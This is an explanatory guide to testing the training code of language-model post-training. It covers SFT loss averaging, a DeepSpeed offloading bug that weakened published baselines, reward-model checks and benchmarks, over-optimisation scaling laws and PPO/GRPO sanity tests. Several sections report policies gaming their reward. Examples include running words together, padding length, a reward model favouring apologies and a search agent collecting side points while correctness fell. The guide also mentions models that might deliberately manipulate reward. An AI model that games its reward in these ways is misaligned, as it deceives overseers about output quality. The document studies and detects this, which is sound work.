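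Examples in the same pack should not attend to one another. Attention is the operation through which a model uses earlier tokens to predict the next, and without a boundary the model can read the previous conversation while answering the current one. *Dataset Decomposition* (Pouransari, Li and colleagues) notes that recent attention software can block this. The training code still has to tell the software where each example begins and ends. A leak may not raise the loss, because the model can learn to ignore the unrelated text.

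To test for a leak, an engineer can change a word in the first example of a pack and recompute the token probabilities in the second. These probabilities should not change at all. The engineer can also run the second example alone and check that its probabilities match those from the pack up to rounding.

### Splitting a batch

A large batch may not fit in memory. Gradient accumulation splits it into micro-batches, processes them in turn, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. Apart from rounding, the update should be the same as if the whole batch had been processed together.

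Suppose one micro-batch has 10 response tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the summed losses and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the token counts, averaging over tokens gives

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{S_1 + S_2}{n_1 + n_2} = \frac{20 + 90}{10 + 90} = 1.10$$

Averaging within each micro-batch, and then across the two, gives

$$L_{\text{batch}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{n_1} + \frac{S_2}{n_2}\right) = \frac{2.0 + 1.0}{2} = 1.50$$

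The gradients change in the same way. In the second calculation, each token in the short micro-batch has nine times the weight of a token in the long one. The error disappears when all micro-batches have the same number of response tokens, so a test on examples of equal length would not catch it.

This error was widespread in 2024. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) describes runs with an effective batch size of 16, split into micro-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The loss curves should have matched, but the loss was higher with more splitting. The curves matched when the developers removed the division by token count, which identified the division as the cause. The faulty method can also give a lower loss than the correct one. If the two averages in the example above are swapped, the faulty method gives 1.50 and the correct one 1.90. Unsloth claims that the faulty method always gives a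 higher loss, but its proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) corrects this error by summing the loss over all the micro-batches and dividing by the total number of tokens that count toward the loss. The Tulu 3 developers had run into the same error when models trained in their own framework scored worse than models trained elsewhere. They switched to summing the loss without dividing, which also weights all tokens equally but requires a different learning rate.

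The loss can also be averaged over conversations instead of tokens, so that a long reply counts no more than a short one. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an account of training a small Tamil-language model, treats the two as alternative settings. Either is fine if the team chose it, but the weighting shouldn't change because someone reduced the micro-batch size to save memory.

For the test, the engineer turns off dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, and runs the same examples from the same starting weights, once as a single batch and once as several micro-batches of unequal length. The loss, the gradients and the weights after one update should all agree closely. Comparing only the weights can miss a gradient that is wrong by a constant factor, because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients and largely cancels the factor. Checking the gradients alone is not enough either,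 because a correct gradient may never reach the optimiser.

Rounding can also erase an update after the optimiser has calculated it. The early Agaram SFT runs lost many small updates this way because the code updated BF16 weights directly, with no FP32 copy. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. A typical Adam update is about the size of the learning rate, which was 0.000005, far too small to move the weight to the next number. BF16 numbers are more closely spaced near zero, so weights very close to zero can still move and the loss keeps falling. Counting how many weights change in one step exposes the problem.

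### Two errors that changed a published ranking

Such errors can distort published comparisons between training methods. Several recent papers had claimed that mixed-policy methods, which combine imitation of expert solutions with reinforcement learning, beat the usual SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026), a study of maths with verifiable rewards, reports that software errors had weakened some of the SFT baselines behind those claims.

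The larger error was in DeepSpeed. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser in the computer's main memory, which is called offloading. It then has to copy the gradients there, but the code that did this ran only for the first micro-batch. Later micro-batches added their gradients correctly on the GPU, but the optimiser never received them. With four micro-batches per update, three quarters of the examples would have had no effect on the weights.

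DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* introduced the error in September 2024. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, which fixed it, a comment on the earlier change had already pointed out the problem. The error affected TRL, OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and any other framework that used offloading with ZeRO stage 1 or 2, two of DeepSpeed's memory-saving modes.

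The smaller error was the averaging mistake described above, which was still present in OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory more than a year after Hugging Face published its remedy. It also occurred across devices, since each device averaged its own loss before the system averaged the gradients. Limozin and colleagues suggest that it came from pretraining code, where packing gives every device the same number of tokens. Their repair adds up the token counts from all $D$ devices to get a total $N$, and computes the loss on device $k$ as

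$$L_k = D\,\frac{S_k}{N}$$

where $S_k$ is the sum of the token losses on that device. The system later averages over devices, which divides by $D$ and leaves the total loss divided by the total number of tokens.

Running the same SFT job in OpenRLHF and in verl, an independent framework that doesn't use DeepSpeed, exposed both errors. The averaging error made the loss jump from step to step, while the DeepSpeed error shifted its average level. The DeepSpeed error also held the gradient norm far below verl's. Without verl's curve for comparison, a low and steady gradient norm would probably have looked reassuring. A run that kept DeepSpeed's optimiser on the GPU matched both verl and the repaired version, which narrowed the fault to offloading.

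The scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT. The average covers six benchmarks, and the ± values are standard deviations over three training runs.

| SFT configuration | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 25.8 | 85.9 | 43.8 | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging repaired | 28.7 | 85.5 | 44.0 | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Offloading repaired | 35.1 | 88.6 | 49.4 | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
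| Both repaired | 34.9 | 89.7 | 49.8 | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 33.6 | 90.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

Fixing the offloading error added about 5 points, far more than the variation between runs. Fixing the averaging error added 0.8 points alone and 0.6 when the offloading error was also fixed. With three runs per configuration, these two smaller gains are too close to the noise to give a good estimate of the effect's size, but the steadier loss curve is good evidence that the averaging fix worked.

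The DeepSpeed error biased the comparisons because it affected only one side. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl and escaped it, while their authors trained the competing SFT baselines in affected frameworks or copied baseline scores from papers that had. With a sound baseline, the ranking on maths changed:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
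| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 14.4 |

The two columns average different sets of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column. The ReLIFT and LUFFY scores come from single reruns by Limozin and colleagues, and LUFFY's rerun fell short of its published 50.1. Even the published score is well below the ordinary sequence's. A version of that sequence with only 50 reinforcement learning steps scored 55.6 on Qwen and used a little over half of LUFFY's estimated compute.

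The Llama margins are less reliable than they look because the table compares scores from different prompt templates. The scores for SRFT, HPT and Prefix-RFT come from their own papers, which used a simpler template because Llama reportedly couldn't follow the full one. After correct SFT, Llama followed the full template without trouble, which suggests that the earlier failures came from poor training rather than a limit of the model. On science and general knowledge questions, SRFT still led on Qwen, 62.5 to 59.9.

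Poor settings can weaken a baseline as much as software errors can. SRFT used a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues reran SFT with those settings in working software, it averaged 48.3, the same score as the OpenRLHF run with both errors. They couldn't confirm the exact SFT set-up behind ReLIFT or HPT, and none of these comparisons tested a mixed-policy method on top of a correctly trained SFT model. So the study undermines the published comparisons but doesn't show that mixed-policy training is useless.

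DeepSpeed has had other errors of this kind. According to a later DeepSpeed note on the fix, versions 0.18.6 to 0.18.10 left part of the gradient out of the average across devices. Runs with the same effective batch size gave increasingly different results when their per-device batch sizes differed. A team should therefore repeat the split-batch test after each software update, using the real job's offloading and device settings.

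### Memorising a few examples

Training the model to memorise about eight examples can test most of the SFT stage, if the team checks more than the average loss. The examples should have different prompts, vary in response length, and stay in a fixed order. The run should use the same accumulation and offloading settings as the full job.

The loss on each example should then approach zero. With eight examples in four micro-batches of two on one device, the DeepSpeed offloading error would have caused the model to memorise the first two examples but learn little from the other six. Shuffling would have hidden the error, because every example would sometimes have been in the first micro-batch.

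Next, the engineer gives each prompt to the sampling software, which picks the most likely token at every step. The model should reproduce the response exactly and then stop. If it keeps generating text, it probably wasn't trained on the EOS token. If it reproduces the response when the prompt is in the trainer's format but not when the sampling software formats the prompt, the two templates probably differ. A gap or a wrong passage in the middle may mean that the mask excluded those tokens from the loss.

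Even this version of the test can miss a mask that covers too much. It can also miss the averaging error, because the loss on every example can reach zero however the examples are weighted. An engineer still has to read the mask and compare the gradients from a split batch with those from the same batch processed whole.

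## Testing the reward model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, so it inherits any fault in the template or the EOS token. Errors in the training code may also produce a different model from the one the team intended. Even if the code is correct, the reward model may give high scores to answers that people dislike. An engineer can find most coding errors with arithmetic, but only human labels can show whether the scores match human judgement, and that match can change as the policy changes.

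### Checks on the code

An engineer can first pass known margins to the loss function, where the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A margin of 0 should give a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A margin of 1 should give a probability of 0.731 and a loss of 0.313, and a margin of −1 should give a probability of 0.269 and a loss of 1.313.

The loss should start near 0.693, but rarely at exactly that value. Huang and colleagues draw the weights of the new output layer at random, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the width of the model's internal vectors, so the first scores differ slightly. If the margins had a standard deviation of 1, the loss would start at about 0.81. Setting the output layer to zero for one batch should give exactly 0.693. If the loss stays at exactly 0.693 when the layer is not zero, the code may be comparing each response with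 itself.

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a held-out set should turn an accuracy of 69% into 31%. It should also raise the average loss by exactly the average margin $m$, because

$$\log(1+e^{m}) - \log(1+e^{-m}) = m$$

A small model trained on swapped labels should rank most pairs in the opposite order. If its ranking doesn't change, the labels are not reaching the loss. This test also catches a reversed sign, an error that spoiled an OpenAI run in 2019.

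A response's score should not depend on padding or on the other responses in the batch. To check this, an engineer can score the same hundred responses one at a time and in mixed batches, with padding on the left and then on the right. In Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, switching the padding side shifted the average score by about 0.0005, which is negligible next to the scores' standard deviation of about 1.9. Because errors can cancel in an average, it is also useful to check the largest change in any single response's score. Left padding affects scores more if the code counts padding tokens when it numbers positions. In an earlier reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang and colleagues had to number positions from the first real token to match the original outputs.

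The code must also read the score at the right token. Training uses only the score at the EOS token, so the scores at other positions mean little. One summary in the later study ends with "leave me alone?" and scores 0.65 at the EOS token, 0.24 at the question mark and −1.83 at "alone". The code finds the EOS token by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one place. If the EOS token doubled as padding, the search would stop at the EOS token itself, step back to the question mark and return 0.24. A reward model trained with the same mistake would learn to put its score one token earlier. A mismatch between the training code and the code that scores rollouts is worse, so a test should check that both give the same scores to a few saved responses.

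Finally, the team can replace the human labels with a simple rule, such as preferring whichever response has the word "therefore" in its last sentence. Held-out accuracy should approach 100% on pairs where only one response has the word there. Code that cuts off the ends of long responses will fail this test. The test helps identify bugs because mediocre accuracy on real data could also come from disagreement between annotators.

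### Agreement with people

Even a sound reward model often disagrees with people. Huang and colleagues trained reward models on 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with four random seeds at each model size.

| Agreement with | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on Reddit posts | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| People, on news articles | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

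The second row is encouraging because the training data contained no news articles. The held-out Reddit data are also harder than the training data, with 241 different pairings of summary sources instead of 47. On Reddit posts, accuracy varied by no more than 0.4 points between seeds. The average score varied far more, with a standard deviation of 2.4 at the middle size, because the loss doesn't fix the scores' zero point. Huang and colleagues therefore shift the scores after training so that human-written reference summaries average zero.

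Overall accuracy hides large differences between subsets of the data. The smallest model scored 50.8% on one batch of annotations and 77.1% on another. The largest scored 79.5% on pairs with a confidence rating of 1, below 60% at ratings 4 and 6, and 76.5% at 9. Huang and colleagues read 1 as very low confidence and find the high accuracy there odd. The scale more likely runs from a strong preference for one summary at 1 to a strong preference for the other at 9, since accuracy is lowest in the middle and the results contain no rating of 5. On that reading, the model is most accurate where annotators were surest, as expected.

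The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance, although its accuracy on human labels was only six points below the largest model's. In two runs that trained a 1-billion-parameter policy, the training reward rose and the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, but GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together. Checking agreement with a second judge may therefore reveal problems that held-out accuracy does not, though this is only one case.

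### Calibration and controlled pairs

A reward model is well calibrated if its margins accurately predict how often it agrees with people. Among pairs with a margin near 1, for example, it should agree about 73% of the time. Engineers can group held-out pairs by margin and plot each group's accuracy against the formula. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the margin but did not follow the formula's curve.

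Calibration matters even when the reward model ranks responses correctly. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on policy optimisation as halving the KL coefficient $\beta$. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that reward models lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, and more on unfamiliar responses. The models were overconfident on responses slightly outside the training distribution, which a policy probably produces first as it moves away from the SFT model.

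Controlled pairs are two responses that differ in only one respect, so their scores can show what the reward model responds to. A team can take 200 good answers, add an apology or a closing paragraph with no new content to each, and measure how the scores change. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Held-out accuracy could miss this if apologies happened to appear in the better answers. Other pairs can keep the style fixed and change one fact. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests for style bias and subtle errors of content. Long-form RewardBench also varies the length of the response and the position of the error, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

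Some questions have several equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If it scored "red" 3 points above "green", policy optimisation would push the language model to answer "red" every time, even though "green" is equally correct.

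### Benchmark scores and the trained policy

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. Except for questions with several good answers, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Models that led the first RewardBench score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2.

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They first used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Across 113 reward models, with n = 16, the correlation between benchmark score and performance on ordinary tasks was 0.87.

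They then used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, and the benchmark was much less informative. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model. Only the reward models with low benchmark scores produced clearly worse policies.

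The reward model's compatibility with the policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different post-trained model than the policy, even though both were built from the same Llama base model. They also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues advise teams to reuse the recipe of a successful reward model on their own models instead of downloading the finished model.

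In earlier work, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the first RewardBench and RLHF results among the top models.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which are language models that write out a judgement instead of just a score. The two performed similarly on standard benchmarks, and each then supplied the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

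In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward partly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, response length stayed much more stable and accuracy on a maths competition was about 3% higher. RewardBench scores generally tracked reward-model quality, but a reward model with a higher score did not reliably produce a better policy.

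Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, which may explain part of the problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors don't harm policy optimisation and some even help. For example, an error about two responses the policy almost never writes should matter little. Weighting errors by their likely harm usually improved the correlation with the trained policy's performance, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a significantly higher correlation than other benchmarks for both best-of-n and PPO. This claim comes from the benchmark's own developers and concerns matching individual users' tastes.

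Benchmarks therefore help reject poor reward models, but they are a bad way to choose among decent ones. A short training run with the team's own policy, scored by a separate judge, is better evidence for that choice.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Measuring it with human labellers would require new labels at many points in each run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a model in place of the labellers.

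"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The paper trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. It then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

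The gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R_{\text{bon}}$ is the gain in gold score from best-of-n, and $R_{\text{RL}}$ is the gain from reinforcement learning with PPO. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ here is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 with a gain of 1.36, and the gain falls to zero by a divergence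 of 55.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that it still fit. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their peaks were higher and came later. In the best-of-n formula, halving $\beta$ doubles the maximum gain. More training data helped too, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, unlike training on the same data four times, which gave no gain.

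Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop moving away sooner, much as ending the run early would, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

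Two mechanisms probably account for most of the curve. The first is noise in the proxy score. If the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, choosing responses with high proxy scores partly selects for responses whose scores were raised by noise. When the noise and the true score have equal variance, the true score rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. But this kind of noise cannot make the true score fall. The fall probably comes from the second mechanism, which is that the reward model misjudges responses unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

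The same pattern appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the gold-model design to study combining several reward models.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, they derive a maximum gain that grows roughly as

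$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The policy misses some of the possible gain if $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, and risks over-optimisation if $K$ is much larger. Adding data brings steeply diminishing returns. In the simplest form of the law, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 11%.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted well, with $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99, and $R^2$ was still about 0.95 after random noise had changed a third of the labels. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. The gold model, which supplied all the preferences, is itself a neural network and may share errors with the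 proxies that people would not make.

### Why a stronger policy can break the reward model

A reward model that worked with a small policy in a short test may fail in the full run. The direct evidence doesn't suggest that this happens because larger policies are better at finding flaws. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same reward model. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. However, Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they think their scaling laws may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

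A simpler reason is the length of training. On the invented curve above, a test that stops at a KL divergence of 5 shows a gain of 1.34, while a full run that reaches 30 ends with a gain of 0.82. The short test would show no sign of the decline.

The other likely reason is that a different policy writes different text. In an experiment with Atari games, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score fell sharply. *D2PO* (2024) measured a similar effect in language models. A fixed reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses generally fell during training, at times to about 50%, no better than chance.

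A team should therefore collect fresh human comparisons of the stronger policy's responses at several checkpoints and measure the reward model's accuracy on them. If accuracy drops, the reward model needs new data or the run should stop earlier. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead periodically retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, reweighting them to reflect how the policy has changed. This improved results in summarisation and chat.

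### Telling exploitation from a scoring bug

When the reward rises and the answers get worse, the policy may be exploiting a flaw in the reward model, or the code may be computing the wrong score. The reward curves can look the same in both cases, because the policy learns to raise whatever number the code returns. For example, if a bug gives truncated responses high scores, the policy will learn to write responses that run past the length limit.

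The best first test is to rescore saved responses with independent code. A short script can load the reward model, format each conversation and score it alone, without padding. The script should first reproduce the reward model's known accuracy on held-out pairs, to show that it works. The engineer then runs it on a few hundred saved responses and compares the scores with the rewards logged before any penalty or normalisation. Next, people compare the highest-scoring responses from late in training with earlier ones, without seeing the scores.

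| Rescoring | Human judgement of the high-scoring responses | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the log | Better than earlier ones | No sign of a reward fault |
| Matches the log | Worse than earlier ones | The policy is exploiting the reward model |
| Differs from the log | Worse than earlier ones | A scoring bug, which the policy may be exploiting |
| Differs from the log | Better than earlier ones | A scoring bug that has done little harm so far |

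The human comparison doesn't need many pairs. If people prefer the responses from late in training in only 35% of 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from 50%. Matching scores from the script and the pipeline can only rule out bugs that the two don't share, so the script should not import the pipeline's template or scoring functions.

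Reading the 50 highest-scoring responses often reveals a pattern that the reward model may overvalue, such as repeated apologies, growing length or missing spaces. An engineer can confirm this by adding the feature to ordinary answers and rescoring them. Different scores for identical text suggest a bug. So does any change in the scores of a fixed set of responses during the run, because a frozen reward model should score them the same at every step, apart from rounding.

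All of this requires the team to have saved the responses. Verma recommends logging the full text, each component of the reward, whether the response was truncated, and the version of the reward code, so that engineers can rescore old rollouts after the code changes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also recommends tracking responses that get unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks.

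When the reward is a sum of several terms, it is important to track each term separately. In Verma's search agent, which used verifiable rewards, the total looked good while the share of exactly correct answers fell. The agent was earning points for citing retrieved text, keeping costs down and avoiding repeated searches. The code added the terms as intended, so the fault was in the reward's design. Verma fixed it by giving those extra points only when the answer was correct.

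## Testing policy optimisation

During SFT and reward modelling, the training data stay fixed, so two correct programs should produce nearly the same curves. In policy optimisation, the model generates its own training data. A rounding difference can change one sampled token and with it the rest of the response, so after a few updates two correct programs are training on different text. Engineers therefore can't predict what the reward should be at step 50, but they do know some values exactly before the first update, and they can build artificial tasks with a known best result.

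### What must hold before learning starts

The policy and the reference model both start as copies of the SFT model, so each token has the same probability under both. $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is therefore zero for each token, and the KL estimate is exactly zero. In their reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang and colleagues work through an example with three tokens, to which GPT-2 assigns log-probabilities of −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87. After one update, the differences from the reference are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. The difference for a token is negative when the token has become less likely than under the reference, although the true KL divergence is never negative.

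With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.15 and a reward-model score of 0.4 on the last token, the three token rewards should be 0.05, 0.006 and 0.30. The worked example in the blog post adds $\beta$ times the difference instead of subtracting it, which would reward the policy for drifting. The mistake is probably only in the text, but a component test with these numbers would catch the same mistake in code.

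If KL is not zero at the start, the code may have loaded the wrong checkpoint, left dropout on or miscounted positions around padding. Incorrect handling of temperature is another possible cause. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the model's logits (raw outputs) by $T$ before turning them into probabilities, and the code that computes log-probabilities has to do the same. If one token's logit exceeds its only rival's by 2, its probability is 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.95 at 0.7. If the code omits the division for both models, KL still starts at zero, but training uses different probabilities from those used for sampling. In an informal test, Huang and colleagues found that KL then rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

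Code that compares the policy with itself also returns a KL estimate of zero. To catch this bug, the engineer can add a little noise to the policy's weights and check that the estimate changes.

At the first gradient step on each batch, the probability ratio is exactly 1, so nothing is clipped. In their later summarisation pipeline, Huang and colleagues take four gradient steps on each batch of 512 responses, so in a healthy run the clip fraction should be zero on the first step and usually positive on later ones. They turn dropout off because it would push the first ratios away from 1. The first ratios will be close to 1 but not exactly 1 if the rollouts are stale or if the old log-probabilities come from a rollout engine that rounds differently.

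A ratio of 1 also allows a stronger test. The gradient of the unclipped term is

$$\nabla_\theta\,(\rho_t A_t) = \rho_t\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

When $\rho_t = 1$, this is the REINFORCE gradient. An engineer can write REINFORCE in a few lines, give it the same batch and advantages, and compare the two gradients. They should be equal to within rounding error if both average over tokens in the same way. A reversed sign or a wrong mask in the PPO code would make them differ.

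The value model's first predictions are also known, though they depend on the recipe. OpenAI's 2019 code initialises the value model's output layer to zero, so it predicts 0 for every token. The summarisation pipeline initialises the value model as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions should equal the reward model's outputs at each token.

Finally, the team can set the learning rate to zero and run the whole loop for perhaps 20 steps. Every weight change is proportional to the learning rate, so the model should give a fixed piece of text the same log-probabilities before and after the run. KL should stay at zero and the ratios at 1, even on the fourth gradient step. If any of these values change, something other than the optimiser is changing the model or its outputs, perhaps the copying of weights to the rollout engine. The reward will still vary because the responses are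 random. If the batch average moves by 0.03 with a frozen policy, a rise of 0.03 in the real run isn't evidence that the policy is improving.

### One GRPO group by hand

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a maths problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

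The four advantages add up to zero. At the first gradient step all the ratios are 1, so if the responses have equal length, the surrogate objective is also zero, but its gradient isn't, because each advantage multiplies the gradient of a different response. A logged loss near zero is therefore normal for GRPO and doesn't mean the model has stopped learning.

After the first step the ratios move and the clip matters. The table takes $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and shows four possible tokens.

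| Token from | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Minimum | Does the token still contribute a gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct response | 1.3 | 2.25 | 2.08 | 2.08 | No |
| The correct response | 0.7 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 1.21 | Yes |
| A wrong response | 0.7 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −0.46 | No |
| A wrong response | 1.3 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.75 | Yes |

These four cases make a good component test, because code that takes the maximum instead of the minimum fails all of them.

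If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the code needs a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. With no KL penalty, no weight decay and a fresh optimiser, a batch of such groups should leave the weights unchanged. Later in a run the weights may still change, because Adam keeps a running average of earlier gradients.

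A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties. Suppose it scores four nearly identical answers 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, 0.007, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of 0.01, which may be noise, now has about as much influence as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Teams using GRPO with a reward model should log the spread of rewards before the division. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division, so small differences in reward produce small differences in advantage.

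### Tasks with a known outcome

A toy reward becomes a more exact test when the KL penalty is on, because the best policy then has a formula. Suppose a response earns 1 if it contains the word "river" and 0 otherwise, and the reference model uses the word in a fraction $p$ of its responses. The policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times KL uses it in a fraction $p^*$, where

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

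With $p = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the share should settle near 65%, with a KL divergence of about 0.47. If it climbs to 100%, the penalty is probably missing. If it settles near 40%, the code is probably applying the penalty twice, since 40% is the expected share for $\beta = 1$. The team has to turn off reward whitening and GRPO's division by the standard deviation for this test, because both rescale the reward relative to the penalty.

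The rewarded word should be one the model already uses fairly often, or most groups will contain no example to learn from. Unlike a word reward, a length reward tests whether the policy can learn to produce the EOS token earlier.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from maths problems with verifiable rewards. An ordinary benchmark contains problems the model can never solve, so an accuracy of 60% may reflect either a failure of the algorithm or the model's limit. Qi, Liu and colleagues removed this ambiguity by choosing problems to suit the model.

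Qi and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. It answered each problem in the MATH dataset 40 times, and they kept the 1,460 problems that it got right between 20% and 80% of the time. The model had answered each of these correctly at least eight times, so a sound method should in theory reach 100% accuracy on them. A method passes if its training accuracy settles above a high threshold, such as 95%. Each training step used eight responses to each of 64 problems and included four gradient updates. Training ran on eight A100 GPUs.

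Accuracy with standard GRPO peaked at 73% in the verl training framework and 84% in the Oat framework, then collapsed. A version that corrects each token's probability for differences between the rollout engine and the trainer reached 82% in verl and 88% in Oat before it also collapsed.

A failure shows that something in the loop is wrong, but the cause could be the algorithm, the code or the numerics. Qi and colleagues call failure a strong sign of an ill-suited algorithm, but in their own results, methods that collapsed in BF16 passed once both programs used FP16. They also had to fix a bug in verl's Dr. GRPO code before they could run the test, and the 11-point gap between frameworks shows that the result depends on more than the formula.

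The policy sees the same 1,460 questions over and over, so high training accuracy shows that the optimiser works but not that the model does better on new problems. The questions also have to suit the model being trained. Another team would need to select them by sampling from its own starting checkpoint, since a stronger model would find many of these questions too easy.

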